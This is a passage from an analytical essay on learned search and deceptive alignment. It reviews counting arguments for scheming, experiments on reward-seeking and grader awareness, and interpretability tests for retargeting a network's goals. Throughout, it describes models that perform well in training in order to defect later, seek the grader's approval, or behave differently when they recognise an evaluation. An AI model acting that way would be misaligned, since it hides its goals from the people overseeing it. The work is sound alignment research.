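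"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model's objective must extend across training updates, so that what later versions of the model do affects whether the objective is achieved. The model must represent the fact that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and at least roughly what that objective is. And it must predict that the threat of modification will eventually end.

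None of these conditions mentions search, but the robot has to compare two courses of action, and it has never experienced the benefit of waiting. Hubinger and colleagues think a model would struggle to discover through exploration that the threat can disappear, so it would need to work this out by reasoning or start with some expectation that training will end. Deceptive alignment is therefore hard to get from heuristics that training reinforced one at a time.

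The argument can apply to a model that doesn't list options and score them. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski points out that a system can keep its knowledge of the goal separate from its knowledge of the world and combine the two by direct calculation. Training could then raise the system's score by improving its knowledge of the world, including what its trainers want, while its goal stayed the same. So the argument seems to need a system that works out how its actions would affect a goal of its own. This is a weaker requirement than search in the 2019 sense, but a much stronger one than skilful behaviour.

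### Counting arguments

Deceptive alignment could be possible but unlikely to result from training. Hubinger and colleagues argue that it may be likely, because there are more paths to it than to robust alignment. A model that meets the three conditions has an incentive of its own to learn the base objective. Once it has learned the base objective and acts accordingly, training does little to change the model's own objective, which may then become fixed. Most objectives that fit the training data differ from the base objective on other inputs, so the one that becomes fixed is probably wrong.

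A deceptive model has to spend computation looking for chances to defect, which could make it slightly worse at the task. But its description may be shorter, because it can learn about the base objective from its surroundings and doesn't need to store all of it.

Joe Carlsmith examined the counting argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Carlsmith uses "schemer" to mean a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. The argument is that a model needs fairly specific goals to perform well for other reasons, while a very wide range of long-term goals could give it a reason to scheme. Carlsmith does not assume that every goal is equally likely, and relies more on a looser version of the argument. In that version, there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something about training rules it out. Carlsmith put the probability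 of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed models that understand their situation and come from standard training methods.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both, yet trained networks often do well on new data. Hubinger answered that we should count the programs or weight settings that implement each function, rather than the functions themselves, and that this gives the functions that generalise a large advantage.

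The chance of learning a wrong objective depends heavily on how likely each objective that fits the training data is. Suppose twenty yes-or-no details specify an objective and the training data settles twelve of them. Then 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 objectives fit the data, and only one is intended. If all are equally likely, the chance of a wrong objective is 99.6%. If instead each wrong objective takes 8 more bits to describe than the intended one, and every extra bit halves its probability, the chance falls to about 50%. Hubinger and colleagues expect that in most cases several wrong objectives are probably simpler than the intended one, because there are so many of them. Nobody has measured this for a realistic model. Counting weight settings may not be enough either, since Pakman and colleagues found that gradient descent reached networks that generalised better than typical networks with the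 same training accuracy.

Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a network has a slot that any goal could fill. If a goal is just a summary of how a network behaves in many situations, we can't hold the network's abilities fixed and count the goals it might have had. This disagreement is about which algorithm the network learns. Carlsmith likewise distinguishes "clean" goal-directedness, where the goal is separable from the ability to achieve it, from a "messy" kind where the two are entangled. The Sokoban network looks messy because its goal and planning procedure share the same weights, but it is a poor guide to a large language model.

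I think Belrose and Pope succeed in showing that a bare count of goals is no evidence.

The looser version still holds, because it is only the claim that nobody has a good reason to dismiss the possibility. In Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, the core problem is that researchers have no argument that rules out misaligned mesa-optimisers, even where one might expect one.

### An illustrative calculation

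The following figures are invented to show how uncertainty about the algorithm affects an estimate. Let p be the chance that a future model contains a search of the relevant kind, and q the chance that such a search would have a misaligned target. If p is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 and q from 0.1 to 0.5, pq ranges from 0.01 to 0.45, so the highest estimate is 45 times the lowest. If we knew that p was 0.5, pq would range from 0.05 to 0.25, a factor of five.

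The product leaves out harm that needs no search. If r is the chance of comparably harmful misalignment in a model without the relevant search, the total is

pq + (1 − p)r.

With r = 0.2, the total ranges from 0.11 to 0.47. The low end has risen a lot, while the high end has barely risen. The table shows the total for q = 0.3.

| Chance of harm without search | Search unlikely (p = 0.1) | Search likely (p = 0.9) |
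|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| r = 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| r = 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Finding out whether the model searches changes the estimate by a factor of nine in the first row and not at all in the last. The size of the change depends on the difference between q and r, which is how much more dangerous a model becomes if it searches. People who disagree about the importance of learned search may agree about p but disagree about this difference.

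The two factors also have to use the same definition of search. Someone could reach p = 0.9 by counting anything like path-merging as search, and q = 0.5 by imagining an agent that plans about the whole world. Multiplying these gives 0.45, but that value of q doesn't apply to most of the systems counted in p.

### Misalignment without search

Demski argues that equally effective systems are equally concerning, which implies that r could be close to q. Demski uses "mesa-controller" for any learned policy that effectively steers towards an objective, whether or not it searches. Richard Ngo objected that this covers every highly competent policy, so Demski narrowed the term to exclude completely myopic systems, such as one that answers questions well but doesn't steer anything beyond the present answer.

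According to Demski, a network could learn effective strategies for an objective that nobody trained it on because a realistic network compresses its strategies, and a compressed strategy can generalize incorrectly to new cases.

In Barnett's example of a key-seeking network, the agent needs keys to open chests and earns a reward only for opening chests. If training levels have few keys and many chests, going to the nearest key is nearly always a good move. In a level with ten keys and three chests, an agent that kept doing this would spend much of its time collecting seven keys it couldn't use. It would appear to want keys, but a feed-forward network can follow the nearest-key rule without comparing plans.

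Similar failures have occurred in experiments. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin it was rewarded for. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Lauro Langosco and others moved it in 2022, the agent often ran past it, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. The paper also mentions a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray.

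These cases show that a system can have a wrong goal, or something that looks like one, without search. They are weaker evidence that harm on the scale of deceptive alignment can happen without it. The classifier wasn't steering towards anything, and the coin agent could only do what it had practised. *malign generalization without internal search* argues that an agent could keep its abilities and lose the intended objective just by having different heuristics for different situations. One comment on it compares this to ants, which can get stuck following one another in a circle, called a "death spiral". But a colony in a death spiral has stopped functioning, and the main worry is a system that keeps functioning well.

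Demski raises a related objection to the broad definition, which is that if a system has no explicit goal, one misaligned behaviour gives little reason to expect others that serve the same end. Many small errors in different directions might do a lot of damage, but they wouldn't form a plan. Demski doesn't think this justifies ignoring mesa-controllers, but suggests that an explicit representation of values might be a more useful criterion than search.

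### The case for a mechanistic definition

On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger explained why the 2019 paper defined optimisers by their internal workings. The host, Daniel Filan, had suggested that behaviour might be easier to reason about, since gradient descent mostly selects for behaviour and researchers know little about what happens inside networks.

Hubinger agreed about gradient descent, but answered that a model with an internal objective and a model with a collection of heuristics can behave identically in training and then generalise very differently. Since both have the same training loss, which one training produces depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. That bias depends on the internal structure of the solutions, so Hubinger argued that we can't ask whether training favours optimisers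 without knowing what an optimiser looks like internally.

Filan also asked why developers couldn't train on the situations the model will encounter in use. Hubinger replied that even a model that never stops training has to respond to each new input before anyone can correct the response. That is usually fine, but some mistakes might be impossible to undo.

This is a good argument for studying mechanisms, but it doesn't single out search, because it would apply equally well to a definition based on explicit goals. The mechanistic definition also hasn't yet led to the answer it was meant to make possible, because whether search counts as simple still depends on the architecture and on which measure of simplicity is right.

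### Measuring reward-seeking

Some researchers now study what training selects for without assuming that the model learns a particular algorithm. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, for example, studied reward-seeking. A reward-seeker represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that cares about the developers' intentions.

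To separate the two, the researchers changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other's it is the reverse. They then compared how the copies behaved, using the difference in log odds, or logits, for some of their results:

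Δ = logit R<sub>1</sub> − logit R<sub>2</sub>.

R<sub>1</sub> is how often the model shows a behaviour when it believes the grader favours that behaviour and the other party opposes it, and R<sub>2</sub> is how often it does so when it believes the reverse. A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader.

They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between finishing its work and keeping a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Δ is therefore about 4.2 for the late version and 0.7 for the earlier one. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also sided increasingly with the grader on matters of style, such as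 which quotation marks to use, while their preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little.

The documents had to give the two parties conflicting preferences. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it only that EU law preferred a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership preferred that style too. Documents with conflicting preferences removed this ambiguity, and by using them on short coding tasks, the researchers correctly identified which party each of three specially trained models had learned to please.

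The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

The method doesn't show whether a model uses search, because a model could pass the test either by reasoning through the consequences of each option or by following a simple rule to do whatever graders like. It is relevant to the second condition for deceptive alignment, that the model has some idea of what training selects for. Højmark and colleagues also report that a monitor found signs of grader awareness in the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model never mentioned grading. But their definition covers both a model that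 wants approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, and only the second is deceptively aligned.

### How traits spread during training

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes a related approach, using a method from population genetics to predict which tendencies reinforcement learning will make more common. A behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning partly predicted its frequency afterwards, but some behaviours changed dramatically. Predictions improved when they also included the behaviour's selective advantage, meaning how much better than average the attempts that showed it scored. The researchers fitted one learning constant to a single run and compared predicted with actual gains across 318 runs.

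In a simplified model, each batch of training multiplies the odds of a behaviour by a fixed factor. Suppose a behaviour appears in 1% of attempts and the factor is 1.05. After 100 batches, its odds are about 131 times as high, and it appears in 57% of attempts. A behaviour that starts at 0.01% with the same factor reaches only 1.3%. With a factor of 1.1, it would reach 58%, so a large enough factor can make up for a behaviour being rare at the start.

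Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others, introduces a more formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study one such pressure and suggests that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

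For example, using the same numbers, suppose reward-seeking starts out a hundred times rarer than a rule that suits one kind of task, and each batch multiplies the weight of any strategy that helps by 1.05. If all 100 batches use one kind of task, both strategies grow equally and reward-seeking stays a hundred times rarer. If the batches are spread evenly over 20 kinds of task, each task-specific rule grows for only five batches, while reward-seeking grows for all 100 and ends up about level with each rule. This argument has the same structure as the 2019 argument that varied environments favour search, but it applies to any strategy that helps on every kind of task, whatever algorithm carries it out.

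In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) proposes the term "cognitive pattern" for any computation inside a model that influences its actions. A cognitive pattern can gain or lose influence during training. A search and a rule for picking up rubbish would both be cognitive patterns.

For tendencies that show up during training, measurements like these could replace much of the calculation with p, q and r, because they estimate how common a harmful behaviour is, whatever produces it. They work less well for the case that worried Hubinger and colleagues most. A deceptively aligned model and an aligned one may earn the same reward. Neither then has a selective advantage, so the factor is 1 and their relative odds don't change. Only a difference in how they work internally, such as the extra computation that deception takes, could favour one over the other. And if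 the model would defect only after deployment, there are no defections to measure during training.

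## What a learned search would need in order to cause misalignment

A deceptively aligned model can earn the same reward as an aligned one, so developers who want to find it before it defects have to look inside it. They also need to know what to look for, since many searches are harmless. Suppose a company trains a system to run a parcel depot and rewards it for every parcel that reaches a customer. In training, couriers marked a parcel as delivered only after handing it over, so a system that aimed at delivery marks would have earned the same reward as one that aimed at deliveries. A search inside this system could cause serious misalignment if it had six properties:

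- It searches over actions that have effects in the world.
- Its target differs from the intended one.
- Its result governs what the system does.
- It stays competent in new situations.
- It plans over a long enough horizon.
- It has enough computation.

A search cannot cause misalignment if it has no effects, has the intended target or does not influence behaviour. A search also needs some degree of competence, horizon and computation to cause misalignment, and more of each makes the harm worse.

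### What each property adds

A learned search can cause harm only if someone or something acts on its result. If the depot's system works out how best to pack a van and nobody uses the answer, a bad answer harms no one. The actions need not be physical, because text has effects when people or programs act on it. To show that a system searches over actions, researchers would have to find the options inside it and show that they represent things it could do. Learning a regression from a prompt is not a search over actions, because it only adjusts an estimate. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise say that it is not agentic behaviour.

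The search's target has to differ from the intended one, because otherwise a bad plan is a mistake rather than misalignment. The difference becomes visible when the two targets require different actions. For example, if the depot starts letting the system enter delivery marks itself, a system that aims for marks can enter them for parcels that are still on the shelf.

The search's result must also control behaviour. The depot's search might find that trick while a learned habit of waiting for the courier's report determines what the system does. Something similar happens in Leela's network, which often finds a winning sacrifice and then plays a quiet move. Researchers can test for control by changing the plan and checking whether the behaviour follows. Bush and colleagues did this in Sokoban levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally walks the short route, but when they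 edited its last layer to represent the long one, it solved the level that way 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random edits of similar size. When the route involved pushing a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

Competence in new situations matters because a wrong target does little harm if the system's skills fail where that target differs from the intended one, as in the mazes with red doors. A test therefore has to measure skill and goal separately, as with the agent that ran past its coin while still avoiding obstacles. Bush and colleagues also give examples of their agent revising its plans when walls appeared or disappeared during a level, which never happened in training.

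*Clarifying mesa-optimization* identifies long-term planning as the ability that most increases the chance of catastrophe. A system with a short horizon can still do harm, since deleting the depot's records takes one step. But deceptive alignment needs a long horizon, because the model has to give up something now for a benefit after training ends. Researchers can measure the horizon by offering the model a choice between a small benefit now and a larger one later, and varying the delay.

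The amount of computation a learned search needs depends on how far heuristics narrow the options. A useful experiment would give the system more time and check whether it gets better at reaching the unintended target. Better performance on the intended task would not show that the search is harmful, since a harmless search also benefits from extra time.

### What form a target takes

In search algorithms that people write, the target is easy to find. NicholasKees and janus point out that in A\* it is a coordinate, and in Monte Carlo tree search it is a function that evaluates positions. A programmer can replace either one without changing the rest of the program. Nobody knows what form the target would take in a learned search, or how it would connect to the rest of the computation.

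The goal may not be a separate component. If every training task has the same goal, the network never has to handle a different one, and the goal can end up spread across the weights that do the planning, as in the Sokoban network. NicholasKees and janus give two reasons why training might still separate them. First, a network that must handle many goals has to take the goal as an input. Second, gradient descent may improve modular systems more easily, because changing a self-contained module only requires adjusting its connections to the rest, while changing a system with entangled parts tends to break something. The Sokoban result isn't evidence for or against the first reason, since that network only ever had one goal.

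A search's target is harder to find when the search creates its own subgoals. To deliver 300 parcels by six o'clock, the depot's system might first work out how to get a van to the north side of town by noon, and for that it might look for a driver who is free at eleven. A researcher who read its activations at that moment could find the subgoal of getting a free driver instead of the goal of delivering the parcels. If the search never referred to its full target, that target would exist only in whatever generates the subgoals and decides when each one is complete. Replacing the subgoal about the driver would disrupt one step, and the system might generate another subgoal.

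Subgoals can also determine whether a search succeeds. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) changed a planner's target without changing the planner or its learned world model. When given a nearby target taken from recorded experience, the planner reached goals it otherwise missed. More searching towards the final goal did not give the same gains. The paper also proves that a planner that scores plans by their distance from the goal can get stuck even when its predictions are perfect. People designed this planner, so it isn't evidence of learned search, but it shows that a search can be given a new target and still fail to reach it because the target is too far away.

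### Aligning a system by changing its target

If a learned search had a separate target, developers could change that target. Wentworth proposes this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Developers would find the system's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, such as what its user intends, then find the search and rewire it to aim at that concept. This would solve inner alignment, because developers wouldn't have to rely on training to produce the right target. They would still have to choose a good target, which is the outer alignment problem.

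The proposal assumes that the system contains a general-purpose search. It also relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different systems learn many of the same concepts, including ones that people use. Wentworth expects complications even if both assumptions hold. Developers would probably have to build the target from the system's own concepts, and they might have to reset it repeatedly during training so that a misaligned system doesn't develop first. Wentworth also doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

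In the comments, one critic expected that the systems we care about would probably not contain such a search. The critic thought that saying they would was a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and that the arguments for it seemed fairly weak. A system might compare ten plans, or even a million, but most of the narrowing down would happen when it generated them. If 2<sup>100</sup> plans are possible, picking one takes 100 bits of selection. Choosing the best of a million supplies about 20 of those bits, and the process that proposed the million supplies the other 80. Changing only the final criterion would not change that process. In the depot, all million plans might be ways to get parcels marked, and even the one that pleases customers most might still serve them poorly.

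Wentworth replied that general methods can generate heuristics for new goals. The critic then distinguished two designs. In one, the whole system searches for ways to achieve a single goal, and training could fill it with heuristics that only help with that goal. In the other, the system calls a search routine on many different problems, and it is unclear which calls developers should change. Wentworth had the second design in mind and would change only the "outermost call", which sets the overall problem, so that the system could still create subgoals. The critic accepted that a learned program could work this way but still expected search to play a minor role.

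Another commenter argued that even a system with a search would perform badly after its goal was changed. Stockfish could search for moves that maximise its number of pawns, but its evaluation of positions and its endgame tables are designed for winning, so they would be little help. Others answered that a system general enough to be dangerous would have to cope with new goals, and that pursuing human values inefficiently might be good enough if competition between AI systems were not too intense.

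The Stockfish argument is a good argument against the proposal, but it gives no reason to think the risk is lower. A search full of heuristics for a wrong target could pursue that target very effectively and be nearly useless for any other. Developers would then have a dangerous system that they could not fix by retargeting it, so retargetability is not one of the six properties.

Retargeting also needs very good interpretability tools. The critic argued that a partial reading of the search would not be enough to rewire it, but that in debate, where AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, even a partial reading of an opponent's activations could provide useful evidence.

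### Reading and changing goals in trained networks

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, came closest to trying this on a real network. They studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that Langosco and others had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

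In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Its choice was not random, since a simple model using three distances predicted it with 82.4% accuracy. One of these distances was the straight line from the fork to the cheese, which seemed to matter even after accounting for the number of steps. A planner looking for the shortest route would use only the number of steps, so this suggests that heuristics at least partly determine where the network goes.

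About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a grid of 256 numbers. Eleven of the channels appeared to mark the location of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the values in these eleven channels with their values from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. They then set just one of the 32,768 numbers to a high value, at a square of their choice, and the network often went there and ignored the real cheese.

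To measure how well this worked, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to each move on the direct route:

P = [π(a<sub>0</sub>|s<sub>0</sub>) × π(a<sub>1</sub>|s<sub>1</sub>) × … × π(a<sub>t−1</sub>|s<sub>t−1</sub>)]<sup>1/t</sup>.

Here π(a|s) is the probability of move a on square s, and t is the number of steps. On 13×13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647 over all squares, and editing all eleven gave 0.695. Even at a probability of 0.7 per step, the network would walk a ten-step route without a detour only about 3% of the time. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers did not find.

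Mini and colleagues reasonably call the network's goal representations retargetable, but the edits probably changed the network's information about where the cheese is without changing its tendency to seek cheese. In another experiment, they subtracted the difference that the presence of cheese makes to the activations, which often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Wentworth's proposal needs a more fundamental change, like making the network seek something other than cheese, and these experiments don't show that anyone could do that.

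Attempts to find goals in language models have had less success. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through text grids towards a goal square. A small non-linear probe could locate the goal from one layer's activations to within two squares on average, even on 15×15 grids. On 11×11 grids, a linear probe correctly identified only 39% of squares, compared with 76% for the non-linear probe.

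They also patched in activations from a prompt with the goal in a different place. This changed the model's move only if they patched every layer at once, and only at the tokens that describe the grid or at the last token before the move. Patching the grid tokens in every layer is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, and patching the last token is close to copying in a different answer. So the model's activations contain the location of the goal, but nobody has found a separate part that represents it as a target.

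Probes can still help to explain behaviour. On average, 58% of the agent's moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the grid decoded from its activations, so many of its errors look like mistakes about the layout rather than pursuit of a different goal. It is harder to explain why the agent picked up the key in 17% of runs on grids that had a key but no door. This could be a weak second goal, or a habit from training text in which keys are usually worth having.

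Behaviour alone could in principle identify an agent's goal if researchers had enough control over its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues cite a proof of this, but it assumes that the agent pursues its goal optimally, has full information and generalises perfectly, which is unlikely for a language model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to show no misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations for this reason. Changing what a model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, can separate some possible targets, but only if the model accepts the new belief.

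### The moved-target test

Suppose researchers have found where a path-planning agent stores the location of its exit. They change the stored location, leave everything else alone, and watch where the agent goes. A small example shows how different algorithms would respond to this change.

The agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a 7×7 room, at (1, 1), where the first number is the column and the second is the row. In training, the exit was always in the top-right corner, at (7, 7). A wall separates columns 4 and 5 in every row except the top one, so the agent can cross only there.

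A retargetable search works outwards from the stored location until it finds a complete route. An agent that relies on a heuristic takes whichever open step most reduces its straight-line distance to the stored location, goes up if there is a tie, and stops when no step brings it closer. An agent that combines search with heuristics looks up to three steps ahead and goes to the stored location if it can reach it within those steps. Otherwise it follows the moves it learned for the old exit, up the left side and then along the top.

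| Stored location | Retargetable search | Heuristic | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 7), the old exit | Arrives in 12 steps | Arrives in 12 steps | Arrives in 12 steps |
| (6, 5) | Arrives in 13 steps | Stops at (4, 5), at the wall | Arrives in 13 steps |
| (5, 1) | Arrives in 16 steps | Stops at (4, 1), at the wall | Goes to the old exit |
| Squares reached, out of 48 | 48 | 30 | 39 |

All three agents do equally well in training. Moving the target to (6, 5) reveals the heuristic but not the mixture, because that square is within three steps of the learned route. Only moving it to (5, 1) distinguishes all three. Researchers therefore need to try many locations, including some far from any route the agent used in training. They also need large enough mazes, since a mixture that searched six steps ahead would reach every square in this room.

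The cheese network's results look most like the mixture. Editing a location raised the network's chance of reaching it wherever it was, but that chance fell with the location's distance from the path to the top-right corner. A real search can also fail over long distances. The Sokoban network's paths faded on large levels until researchers strengthened the weights that extend them. If strengthening a signal lets an agent reach distant squares, its search was retargetable but weak.

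If the edit fails, researchers can move the visible exit to help find out why. If the agent follows the visible exit but not the edit, it can handle new targets, and the researchers have probably missed another copy of the location. If it follows neither, it may be unable to pursue a new target or to find its way there. Researchers should also repeat the edit at every step in case the agent reads the true location from its input again. They need a control, such as an edit of the same size to other channels, to check that the change doesn't simply disrupt the agent.

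The timing of an edit also matters, because a late edit could make a system look less retargetable than it is. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) tested a robot by moving its target at different points in a task. When the target moved at the start, the predicted grip landed 23 millimetres from the new position on average. When it moved at the latest point tested, the predicted grip landed 136 millimetres away and hardly responded to the change. The paper doesn't examine the mechanism behind this difference.

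Injecting "green" while Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote couplets was a kind of moved-target test. A stricter test would inject words that are hard to lead up to. With those words, a model that only makes the chosen word more likely should do worse than one that plans the whole line.

### Six systems compared

The table applies the six properties to systems from earlier sections, and to the GPT-OSS-20B agent as an example of a system that plans in writing. Each entry is about the system's own task. For example, "shown" for the Sokoban network's horizon means only that it plans far enough ahead to solve levels.

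| System | Searches over actions | Target differs from the intended one | Result governs behaviour | Competent in new situations | Long enough horizon | Enough computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Sokoban network | Shown | Unknown | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Leela's policy network | Unknown | Unknown | Shown in some positions, absent in others | Shown | Shown | Shown |
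| In-context regression in small transformers | Absent | Absent | Shown | Shown | Absent | Shown |
| Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Unknown | Absent | Shown | Unknown | Shown, for one line | Shown |
| GPT-OSS-20B agent | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Shown | Shown, for a few moves | Shown on easy grids |

The thermostat doesn't search, so it can't have any of the properties of a search. Leela's first entry is "unknown" because the evidence that it looks ahead is much stronger than the evidence that it compares alternatives. Leela's target is also hard to judge, because its preference for safe moves could be part of the target or a heuristic that overrides the target.

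None of the six systems has a target known to differ from the intended one. The cheese network heads for the wrong place, but nobody has shown that it searches. These studies do include a network that searches, but none that is known to both search and pursue something unintended. The Sokoban network comes closest to meeting all six conditions, and it is harmless because its actions only move boxes in a game.

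The language-model agent matters most for risk, because people can connect such agents to tools that act outside a game, and the leading agents of late 2026 are far more capable than this one. The most important open question about it is whether its written plan determines what it does. Arghal and colleagues found that once the agent had written its reasoning, its next move was almost certain. The text could be determining the move, or it could be justifying a move that was already fixed. A probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. This suggests that the model has some information about its move before it writes, and that writing adds more. A direct test would replace the route in the agent's text with a different route of the same length. If the text determines the move, the agent should follow the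 new route.
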